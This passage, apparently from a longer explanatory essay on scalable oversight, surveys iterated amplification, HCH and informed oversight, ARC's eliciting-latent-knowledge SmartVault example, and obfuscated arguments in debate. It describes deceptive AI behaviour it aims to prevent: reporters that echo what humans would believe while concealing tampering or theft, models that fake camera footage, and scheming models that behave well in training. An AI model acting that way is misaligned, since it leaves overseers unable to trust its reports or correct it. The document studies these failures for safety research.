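| Admitting ignorance | The judge's ability to tell justified ignorance from evasion | Gap admitted, with a partial remedy |
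| The functor inference | Logical form, plus the agents' agreement on the premises | Reason given, with an open question about human skill |
| Concepts without a mechanical procedure | Nothing general | Gap admitted |
| Handwritten digits | Genuine pixels and a judge trained on known answers | Reason given, by the design of the experiment |

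## How iterated amplification builds answers from smaller questions

In iterated amplification, copies of the model answer every part of the overseer's question, and she combines the answers herself. In a debate, by contrast, the judge follows a single path through a large argument and relies on an opponent to point out the weak point. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person could show a model how to do these tasks or judge how well it had done them.

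One example in the proposal is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. An overseer may be unable to compare the designs as a whole, but she can ask which is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. She can then split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. For construction, she can ask what comparable projects cost.

### One round of training

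Christiano and colleagues call the overseer $H$ and the model $X$, and they write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the two working together. Four things happen in parallel:

1. $H$ takes a question and puts a subquestion to $X$. She reads the answer and asks another, and after a fixed number of these she writes her own answer to the original question.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from the records of these sessions to imitate her, both in choosing subquestions and in combining answers.
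3. $H'$ and $X$ answer many more questions in the same way, which saves $H$'s time.
4. $X$ learns to predict the combined answers directly, without any splitting.

At first $X$ answers at random and is no help. But the overseer can answer some easy questions unaided, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. Once $X$ can answer the easy questions for her, she can answer slightly harder ones, $X$ learns those too, and so on. If all goes well, $X$ ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the overseer.

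Nobody gives $X$ the right answer to a hard question. According to the paper, what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the overseer combines the parts, which usually involves both facts and value judgments. The way she trades a shorter wait against a higher fare can define what "better" means to her, but it can't define how many passengers a new line will carry, which is a matter of fact.

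### Sixty-four boxes

The paper's experiments used five puzzles with exact answers. One of them is equivalent to the following puzzle. Each of 64 boxes holds a slip naming a box, and no two slips name the same one. If you start at box 5 and follow the slips 13 times, where do you end up? To split the question, you can ask $X$ which box is six steps on from box 5, ask $X$ which box is six steps on from that one, and then read one more slip. Each six-step question splits into two three-step questions, which you can answer by reading slips.

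For each puzzle, a program did the splitting and combining in place of a human overseer. The program could also ask "primitive questions", such as what is written on the slip in box 5, and it immediately received the correct answer without consulting $X$. Ordinary algorithms can solve all five puzzles, so $X$'s answers could be checked against the correct ones. $X$ learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples.

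So a model can work up from easy questions to hard ones without seeing a true answer to a hard one. But the process depends on true answers to the primitive questions, which come from outside $X$. Suppose $X$ had to answer those too, and it answered "box 1" to everything. The program would ask about 13 steps, get "box 1" each time, and conclude "box 1". $X$'s answers would then match its amplified answers exactly, so training would not correct them.

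The authors are candid about this setup. They write that their experiments shed no light on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

### "If they knew the answers"

Section 7 of the paper that introduced debate compares it with iterated amplification. Irving and colleagues assume that a person who can't answer a question can still split it into subquestions $q_k$ such that, "if they knew the answers" $a_k$, they could reconstruct the answer to the whole. In the next sentence, the model produces the answers $a_k$, so the same symbol stands first for answers the person knows and then for whatever the model returns.

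If the model's answers happen to be true and the overseer combines them correctly, her conclusion will be true even though she didn't know the answers herself. But she can't tell that it is true, and she will use a false answer just as she would a true one. Her ability to reason from knowledge therefore matters to training only if something makes the model's answers true or lets her notice when they aren't.

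Irving and colleagues end their section by saying that amplification in its basic form assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie, given a human questioner and a human judge. This could serve as the bridging assumption, and they openly state that it is an assumption. They also suggest training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the model's answers, since a person may not think of the right questions.

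Christiano and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption, that an overseer working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The answers to subquestions only have to help a little, so training can still make progress if ten copies together do 10% better than one. They point out that human organisations often outperform individuals. But organisations usually get some feedback from the world, as when an engineering firm learns that one of its bridges has collapsed. If the amplified answers were longer and more confident than the model's own but no more accurate, $X$ would learn to imitate them as readily as it would more accurate ones.

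In the experiments, $X$ learns by predicting answers, so nothing rewards a copy for persuading the overseer, which is an advantage over debate. However, the authors expect that in many important applications, developers would use the amplified overseer to learn a reward and then train $X$ to maximise it. Training could then reward $X$ for being convincing.

### Where the splitting stops

An overseer who can answer the smallest questions herself has a good reason to trust the larger answers built from them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a question about a hundred-page design document. The overseer looks only at small parts of the document, and the hope is that she can keep splitting the question until each smaller one depends on an isolated fact in the text, so that she can check the answer by reading the page.

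The judge has no page to read when a fact is outside her evidence. In the case of the sealed coin, she could split "Is it heads?" into questions about which side was up at the start, how fast the coin spun and how long it was in the air. If she knew the answers precisely enough, she could work out how it landed, so the split meets the condition in the debate paper. But her checking power is still 0, because she can't check any of the answers and a model could invent consistent figures for either result.

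The overseer can look up the answers to some of the transit question's smallest parts, such as what a comparable line cost. For others, such as whether the ground under a proposed tunnel is waterlogged, she must either trust a survey or repeat it. Splitting the question at least shows her that she needs the survey.

### What the overseer would have to know

Christiano described an ideal version of amplification called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best available precise description of a person's enlightened judgment, though he said it had plenty of problems. He didn't know whether practical versions would be as capable as the models inside them, or whether they would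 still reflect the person's judgment.

The definition of HCH covers only what Hugh would say. All the copies start with the same evidence as Hugh, so consulting more of them gives him more thinking but doesn't let him see inside the box.

A trained model may know things that Hugh's copies don't, because it has picked up patterns from more data than any person has read. The overseer then has to work out everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is, a problem Christiano calls *informed oversight*. If a model defends a computer network against attackers, for example, the overseer may see all the same traffic but understand it less well. She may then approve a change the model proposes without realizing that the model's computations indicate it would let an attacker in.

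Christiano argues that the overseer needs to know what the model knows about an action. If she doesn't, and rewards only actions whose benefits she can foresee, the model earns no reward for using its extra understanding to help her, and the system will be less useful than one trained without that restriction. If she also rewards actions she doesn't understand, she can't penalise harm that only the model can predict. This is a good argument that amplification needs informed oversight, but it gives no reason to think that amplification can achieve it. Christiano said it was far from obvious how to guarantee that the overseer's explicit reasoning would capture everything the model had learned.

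In his post *Towards formalizing universality*, he turned the demand into a definition, and he wrote that the alignment of amplification largely depends on whether HCH satisfies it. Let $A$ be the overseer together with all her helpers, and let $C$ be the computation she oversees. Write $\mathbb{E}^A$ and $\mathbb{E}^C$ for what each of them expects, and $\mathbb{E}$ for what some outside observer expects. In the observer's eyes, $A$ *dominates* $C$ if, for every bounded quantity $Y$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

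$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^A,\mathbb{E}^C)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}^A[Y] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^A,\mathbb{E}^C)\,].$$

$A$ dominates $C$ if the observer sides with $A$ whatever she learns about the beliefs of both. Suppose she learns that $A$ puts the chance of a break-in at 30% and $C$ puts it at 80%. She also puts it at 30%, because she thinks $A$'s estimate already accounts for anything useful in $C$'s. A method of oversight is *ascription universal* if, for every computation $C$, it yields an $A$ that dominates $C$ under any reasonable way of reading beliefs into $C$. Christiano hopes that $A$ would need only slightly more computing power than $C$. If $C$ proposed a computer with a working hidden backdoor, $A$'s beliefs would include the existence of the backdoor.

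The definition depends on the observer's trust, which could be misplaced. Christiano says that requiring $A$ to be better informed on every question would be unachievable, and concedes that the weaker condition isn't as good as knowing that $C$'s tricks will fail. An observer who overrated the overseer could find the condition satisfied even if the overseer's verdicts on some facts were unrelated to the truth.

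Christiano then considers which computations would be hard to dominate. Suppose $C$ has searched for axioms that predict past data well, and it deduces its forecasts from them. If the overseer's helpers can see the same data, they can check how well the axioms explain it, trust them on that basis, and repeat the deductions. Their task is harder if $C$ simulates a room with two people in it atom by atom, because they have to find out how the atoms correspond to the people. The hardest case is a method that predicts well for reasons nobody can explain. For this case, Christiano describes what an ideal reasoner might infer from the method's past success, in a discussion he calls "pretty speculative". He also writes that none of the practical versions he lists is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

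Christiano argued that the overseer must know what the model knows, but he only hoped that this was possible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he later founded, argued that even amplified humans can fail to know what the model knows.

### A thousand parts that must all be right

Even when the overseer can check the smallest questions, small errors add up. Suppose an answer rests on 1,000 parts, all of which must be right, and the errors are independent. If each part is 99% reliable, the chance that they are all right is

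$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 0.004%. With an error rate of one in a million per part, the chance is about 99.9%. To do better than a coin toss overall, each part must be right more than about 99.93% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues found a mild form of this in their amplification experiments. The amplified answers at each level of splitting were slightly less accurate than $X$'s answers one level down, because each correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below. Their puzzles needed only a few levels.

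Defenders of amplification can reply that the calculation assumes a badly designed process. Many questions don't need every part to be right, and a comparison of two transit designs can survive a poor estimate of one station's cost. Where every part does matter, the overseer can put each one to several copies and take a majority vote. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, this is very effective:

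| Copies answering each part | Chance the majority is wrong on a part | Chance all 1,000 parts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

But the copies all come from one model, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each part independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a misconception that leads every copy to the same wrong answer. Then the chance that all 1,000 parts are right can't exceed $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, however many copies vote. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI agents for alignment research, argues that shared weights, data and training may make AI errors more correlated than human ones, and that optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that people may also combine correct pieces of research into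 an overconfident conclusion, which voting on the pieces would not prevent.

Checking answers against the evidence protects against errors better than voting does. In the shortest-path puzzle, the program queries $X$ for the first step of a route from $x$ to $y$, then uses a primitive question to test whether a link to that point exists. If it doesn't, the program returns a question mark instead of a distance. Once $X$'s answers fully match its amplified answers, $X$ can't report a distance that is too short. If it gives the distance as five, there must be a real link to a point at a reported distance of four, and so on down to a link that leads straight to the goal. A route of the reported length therefore exists, although there may be a shorter one. To guard against that, the program sometimes requests two candidate first steps and compares their distances, but those distances also come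 from $X$, so an error shared by both can survive.

An overseer can also check only some of the parts. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) contrasts splitting a problem, which requires solving the sub-problems and combining the solutions, with repeated criticism of criticism, which can focus on one doubtful point without solving the rest. This saves a great deal of work, but as in debate, the result then depends on somebody finding the right point to doubt.

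### Splitting questions with real people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested splitting on much less tidy tasks than the 2018 puzzles. They recruited more than 420 people without special expertise and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. For the splitting test, they chose 191 questions on which the model was least confident. The model broke each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People supplied their own answers where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. In amplification, the human overseer does the splitting and combining, so this experiment tests the value of splitting more than it tests the overseer.

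| Task | Change in accuracy with splitting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Factual questions that need a search | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

The figures for single tasks are rough, since the science row is based on about a tenth of a 146-question set. Human checking also contributed little to the gain on long texts, because the model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks for those texts.

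The failure on deception is more informative. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model split the task into questions about gardening. None of them asked whether the AI was deceiving anyone, so a person who knew all the correct answers still couldn't work out the answer to the original question. The debate paper's condition therefore already fails at this point.

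In another part of the study, people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations before answering. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, which was not statistically significant. Like an overseer in amplification, these people read a model's answers and built on them. They made good use of true answers without becoming much better at resisting false ones. Xu and colleagues caution that experts, other models or a better way of splitting questions might give different results.

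### Looking for a flaw in ten thousand lines of code

Amplification helps most when the overseer has the evidence but not the time to go through it. Suppose she wants to know whether a program with ten thousand lines and 500 functions has a security flaw. Many flaws arise between two functions that are harmless separately, for example when one relies on a safety check that the other doesn't make. There are 124,750 pairs, too many for her to examine in an afternoon, but copies of a model could examine them all. If a copy reports a flaw and describes how to exploit it, she can test the report by running the attack, and this test is reliable even if the model was trained to convince her.

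If every copy reports that its pair is safe, she has no attack to run. She can check a sample of the pairs herself, which would reveal frequent mistakes but probably miss a single flaw that all the copies overlook. Splitting the question gives her a much more thorough search than she could make alone, but her belief that the program is safe still depends on the model.

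## Why the eliciting latent knowledge report treats asking and grading as different things

An overseer who has to rely on a model for part of her answer needs the model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made this a separate research problem. Its main example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the building because its sensors and machinery are too complicated for people to operate.

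The system's central part is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and estimates how good each predicted video would look to people. It then carries out the sequence with the best rating.

The overseer can't follow the actions, so she judges plans by the camera footage. A plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a glass copy, or one that feeds the camera a false picture, looks as good to her as one that keeps the thief out. Adding cameras or sending a guard to look would help for a while. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable the system becomes, and they worry that a strong enough system could incapacitate the guard and fake his report.

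If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one is stolen and replaced with a fake, something in its computation must track the fake. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no formal definition of knowledge, but in a case this clear it says that the model knows the diamond is gone. The knowledge is latent because the predicted video doesn't reveal it.

### What "ask" means

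Christiano and colleagues write that if the evaluators could ask the predictor whether the video shows what is really happening, "that would be enough" for them to avoid plans that involve tampering. But they write that they can't train a model directly on such questions, because "there's no way to generate reliable training data" when people would often give the wrong answer themselves.

The two remarks are consistent because "ask" in the first means "ask and get an honest answer". Eliciting Latent Knowledge adds that if the answer is ever "no", the evaluators can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works, which is only good advice if the answers are honest. The first remark is therefore about how useful an honest model would be, and the second is about why it is hard to train one when people can't label the answers.

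With an honest model, the overseer wouldn't need a way to check its answers, just as a patient can do well by trusting a competent and honest doctor. The overseer would then depend entirely on whatever made the model honest. Most of the report is a search for something that would justify the step from asking to judging.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also uses questions that are easy to understand, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" It sets aside questions with ambiguous answers, a restriction called narrow elicitation.

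### Two reporters with the same marks

Developers would add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it. They can train the reporter on cases that people understand, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering would be obvious to the people watching. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already computed what is going on and the reporter only has to put it into words.

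The report's counterexample assumes that the predictor and the overseer each reason with a *Bayes net*. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for how likely each variable's values are, given the variables that point to it. For example, an arrow might run from "rain" to "wet street", and someone who sees a wet street can work backwards to the chance of rain. The overseer's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net may have no such variable and might instead record what is at each point in space.

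A *direct translator* reads the predictor's variables and converts them into the overseer's. It searches the points in space for the diamond, finds it in the robber's pack, and answers that the diamond isn't in the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and answers with its prediction of what a person would conclude from them. If the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal and the person wouldn't suspect anything, it answers that the diamond is there.

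Suppose the developers have 1,000 cases that people can label correctly, including 100 obvious thefts. Both reporters get every case right. The vault then runs 100 new plans, ten of which involve thefts that no person could detect. Assume the predictor models all ten correctly.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 1,000 labelled cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Undetectable thefts reported, out of 10 | 10 | 0 |
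| Correct on the 100 new cases | 100 | 90 |
| Marked correct by the overseer on the 100 new cases | 90 | 100 |

If the overseer accepts that the diamond is safe whenever the direct translator reports it, her checking power is 1. If she does the same with the human simulator, she accepts the claim in all 90 cases where it is true and in all 10 where it is false, so her checking power is 0. The training results are the same for both reporters, so she can't use them to tell which one she has.

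If she labelled the new cases herself, she would think that all 100 diamonds were safe and mark the direct translator wrong on the ten thefts it reported. Further training on those labels would push the reporter towards the human simulator.

The proportion of thefts won't stay at one in ten, either, because the vault searches for plans with good ratings. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, and ten of them tamper with the camera and produce flawless footage. Of the other 990, only ten keep the thief out and also produce flawless footage. Tampering then accounts for 1% of the plans considered but half of those with the best ratings. If the overseer uses a human simulator to screen them, all ten thefts get through.

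Even the first 1,000 labels have to be nearly perfect. If the overseer mislabels a few cases in a predictable way, the human simulator reproduces her mistakes and scores higher than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues think developers could cope with this, for example by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. They say that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They are more worried that the two reporters score equally well when the labels are perfect.

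### One method for asking and another for scoring

An appendix describes the training in pseudo-code that gives the human two methods. `pose_question` takes the footage before the actions, the actions, and the footage afterwards, and returns a question. `loss_for_answer` takes those three inputs plus the question and an answer, and returns a penalty, which is zero for a good answer.

Let $b$, $a$ and $f$ stand for the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage. Let $q$ be the question and $z$ the predictor's internal description of what happened. If $R$ is the reporter and $L$ is the human's scoring method, one step of training computes

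$$\text{penalty} = L\big(b,\,a,\,f,\,q,\,R(q,z)\big).$$

The reporter answers from $z$, but the human scores the answer without seeing $z$. She can penalise "yes" in one case and "no" in another only if something in $b$, $a$ or $f$ lets her tell the cases apart. The actions may contain the difference, but she can't use it if she doesn't understand them. A perfectly concealed theft then looks the same to her as a night with no theft, so she gives "yes" a penalty of zero in both cases.

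According to a comment in the code, the questions should be ones that a human thinks have an unambiguous answer. "Is the diamond still in the room?" meets that condition on the night of the theft, but the human would score the answers wrongly. The program would also run if `loss_for_answer` returned random penalties. A working `pose_question` doesn't make the scores reliable, so an overseer needs a separate reason to trust them.

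### Debate and amplification at their best

The overseer's ignorance lets the human simulator succeed, so an obvious response is to make her better informed. Christiano and colleagues start with a simple way of doing this, in which one person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets some labelled cases wrong.

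But a reporter that imitates a more thorough colleague, who checks all hundred flaws, gets them right. It still misses an attack that depends on something no person knows, such as a way of corrupting a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The operator can't expose this weakness with her labels, because she couldn't have planned the attack either.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" then considers debate and iterated amplification as ways of teaching people what they don't know. It assumes that these methods succeed completely, producing AI assistants that do science as well as they can and honestly explain their results. Christiano, who had worked on both proposals, thought the most severe difficulties were the ones that remain even under that assumption.

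The first of these difficulties is that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks. A computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and nobody has to understand the adjustments. The report uses "doing science" to mean every way people improve their picture of the world through changes they do understand. According to the report, there is no reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same resources. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may take far fewer resources than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

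The amount of computation matters because ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more than training the predictor alone. Otherwise, developers who skip it will have an advantage. If science takes more computation than gradient descent, the overseer and her assistants will run out of computation before they discover everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates this better-informed overseer will then pass every test that she and her assistants can devise, and the vault can still exploit whatever they haven't discovered.

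Christiano and colleagues claim only that it is plausible that some knowledge is easier to reach by gradient descent than by science, and they allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. An overseer with unlimited resources could escape the counterexample if science can eventually reach the same knowledge. But under ARC's research method, one person proposes a training strategy and another describes a possible world in which it fails. The strategy is rejected unless its defender can show that the description is incoherent or that the strategy would work in that world.

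The report plans for the worst case because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to invent another. Some readers may find this standard too strict, and the report acknowledges that the predictors developers build may turn out to use familiar concepts.

The report next considers letting people adopt what gradient descent finds. In a speculative proposal called *imitative generalization*, a computer searches for the change to the overseer's Bayes net that would most improve her predictions. She adopts the change and uses her new understanding to label the hard cases. This would work well if the search added new variables for transistors and left her variables for diamonds and robbers unchanged.

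But the net that predicts best may have no variable for a diamond at all. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this an *ontology mismatch*, because the new model divides the world into different things than hers does. She could use it to predict the footage extremely well and still have no idea how to label "Is the diamond still in the room?" According to the report, a net could also keep the familiar variables but change what they mean, which may be worse because she might not notice.

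Even with a complete, accurate model, an overseer facing an ontology mismatch still needs a translation between the model's variables and her question. In the sealed coin example, the judge lacks only information, and would immediately understand the evidence if someone lifted the lid.

### Would the right translation click into place?

Christiano and colleagues offer some hope. Suppose that aliens who simulate our universe gave us the program, a computer to run it on and a way of watching the result. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years. But with the program, we might find which parts of it correspond to tables and people, and the right correspondence might be obvious once we had it. Our understanding would "click into place", perhaps after only a few years. People could then use this ability to recognise the right translation to train a reporter.

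This is the most attractive form of the step from asking to judging, because the overseer only has to recognise the right translation, not produce it, much as someone can confirm two factors by multiplying them. But people also feel that things have clicked when they hear that a skater's weight melts the ice, which is largely false. That feeling is evidence that a translation is right only if wrong translations rarely produce it.

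A cipher is a useful comparison. Suppose every letter in a long message has been moved the same distance along the alphabet. There are only 25 possible keys, and if one of them produces a page of sensible English, it is almost certainly right. But if each letter can move a different distance, XQFZ decodes as SAFE under one key and as GONE under another. Any message of the right length has a key that produces it, so a sensible result is no evidence that the key is correct.

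If a short translation from a predictor's variables to human concepts turns a vast number of variables into a coherent account of the room, the coherence is unlikely to be an accident. But "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers worst cases in which the correct translation is more complex than the predictor itself, and warns that a reporter could then make up the structure people are looking for. A human simulator would do this particularly well, because it always gives the answers people would expect.

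"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls for a description of how a team of people would establish that a correspondence is correct, for any Bayes net they might receive. It doesn't accept as sufficient the idea that people could perhaps easily recognise the right correspondence. The team might never have time to carry out the procedure, but its existence would show that there was something for the training to aim at. The 2021 report doesn't contain such a procedure.

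### Looking past the answers

Since both reporters give identical answers in training, the report concludes that developers will have to use something besides the answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a theorem. It uses causal influence diagrams, which resemble Bayes nets but add nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. It defines an answer as honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, so an honest agent can still be wrong.

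Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose every training label is right, but some later code has faults too subtle for her to find. An agent that predicts whether the code is correct and an agent that predicts her labels are both optimal in training. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that score equally well, it may produce the second one. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if she makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest, because it has to copy those mistakes.

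The first theorem shows only that training methods with no preference between equally successful agents aren't guaranteed to produce an honest one. This doesn't rule out a solution, despite the paper's title. Training usually favours some kinds of model over others, and experiments are needed to find out how far that produces honest answers. The second theorem also requires agents that are strictly optimal, and a real model could fall slightly short of the maximum and stay honest. Friedl and colleagues state that they set aside ontology mismatch and offer no solution.

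"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tries to make training favour the direct translator over the human simulator by adding penalties that depend on how a reporter works. It first suggests penalising complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But as the predictor grows, the dictionary can grow too, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor describes the world atom by atom, the entry for "diamond" may become so complicated that the human simulator is eventually the simpler of the two.

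A second penalty depends on how early a reporter can answer. The predictor has to compute that a thief takes the diamond before it can compute the final video, so an honest reporter can answer early, while a human simulator has to wait for the video. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a counterexample in which the thief first tampers with the camera so that nobody will ever notice anything, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once he has tampered with the camera, a human simulator can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, and it can give that answer before the predictor has computed whether he takes it.

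"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations. If two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, and the reporter mentions it only for the plan where a person could see it, that is suspicious. The report says a dishonest reporter could probably learn to pass such checks too, but might have to do so much extra work that honesty would be easier. It doesn't treat its argument against consistency checks as conclusive.

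"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" was most excited about a approach it called vague, which was to look for the *reason* that a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room one minute to be there the next. A direct translator's answers fit that expectation because something in the predictor represents the diamond staying where it is, whereas a human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that a person would accept. If developers could tell these reasons apart, they could train the reporter towards honesty even when the overseer would be fooled.

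### Whether the worst case has a solution

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues had no strategy that survived all of their own counterexamples, but they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made it difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their view of the problem.

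The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). It is still interested in the reasons behind a model's outputs. ARC's summaries of the follow-up work describe an attempt to find structure inside a model by searching for the reason that parts of its output are correlated. In the SmartVault, the footage at ten and eleven minutes past the hour normally shows the same diamond because the diamond hasn't moved. After a theft, the two images might match because a recording is playing.

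By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on a more general problem, which one of its researchers describes in a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC wants to analyse the algorithm inside a model to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic, without waiting for a catastrophe to turn up in tests. ARC calls such an estimate *mechanistic* if the estimate never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A thousand correct answers about the diamond would therefore not count as evidence about the next hundred. An overseer with a human simulator would make the mistake of treating them as evidence.

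ARC can already do this for a simple type of neural network with random weights, where its method is more efficient on average than running the network on random inputs. But training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and according to the same account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to take that structure into account. The account also describes an obstacle that wasn't among the 2021 counterexamples. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. Looking for latent knowledge in a finished model would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled like that, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

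The part of this plan closest to the SmartVault is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means telling whether an output looks good for the right reasons. It could alert an overseer when the camera shows a diamond for some reason other than the diamond being there. According to the Alignment Research Center account, this ingredient is optional, nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside for now.

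Critics doubt that explanations will capture what matters. David Matolcsi set out a series of objections in 2025, and the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes one about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training because it has other aims for later. Scheming may be irrelevant to the model's measured performance, so a method that looks for explanations would have to explain it reliably while ignoring countless other features that are also irrelevant to performance. The critic could see no way to do this. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers to most of the questions, but admitted that these might not be more comforting.

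Another critic, commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, thought ARC's ideas were good but wanted a less ambitious version that would test the assumptions researchers make when they analyse a model, without aiming at a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since it began working on such explanations.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before systems become broadly superhuman. This could happen, for example, if people who can't trust the advice they get fail to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. An overseer in that position can ask any question and still be unable to use the answer.

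He describes ARC's alternative as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, which he puts at less than 50–50, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. This second bet closely resembles the question that the AlphaFold example raised in 2021, except that a computer would now search for the explanations by gradient descent, instead of people finding them by doing science.

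Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His earlier 50% estimate was for whether a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at all. The 10% estimate covers a different and broader set of goals and includes a time limit, so the lower number doesn't mean that his estimate has fallen. If the bets are going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

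## Whether checking one step of an argument settles the whole claim

The ELK report examined what debate would miss even if it worked perfectly. A year earlier, Christiano had helped find a reason to doubt that debate works at all on long arguments. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described tests in which people served as both debaters and judges. Two debaters argued about a physics problem, such as one about icebergs or a ball on a string, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge was someone who found such problems hard.

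At first the dishonest debaters used simple tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Evasive debaters had to commit to a list of claims, one of which the debate would then examine. Others used a word vaguely and later chose whichever meaning suited them. *Cross-examination* dealt with that: the opponent may question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of speaking, which knows nothing of what came later. (For human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate stood in for the copy.)

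One tactic still worked after all the changes. Suppose an inventor presents a perpetual-motion machine with forty moving weights and a page of calculations for each. A physicist knows from the conservation of energy that the machine won't run forever, but he can't use that principle to find which page contains the mistake. If the judge asks him to point to it, he can only guess.

### One bad step in a million

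An *obfuscated argument* has a false conclusion and so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the faulty one. If Bob, the debater attacking the argument, can only guess which half to attack each time it is split, he will reach a single bad step among a million in about one debate in a million.

The judge does little better by inspecting steps at random. If one step in a million is bad and she inspects 100, her chance of finding it is

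$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.01\%.$$

If she accepts every argument in which she finds no mistake, she accepts all the sound ones and 99.99% of these unsound ones, so her checking power is 0.0001. She would have to read half a million steps for an even chance. Random inspection works much better when a false conclusion needs many bad steps:

| Bad steps in a million | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one |
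|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.4% |

The judge could instead reject any long argument that the other debater calls flawed, even if he can't say where. But then a liar could defeat every long honest argument by claiming it has a flaw somewhere. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who defends it and one who calls it flawed, and a step that looks fine when she checks it.

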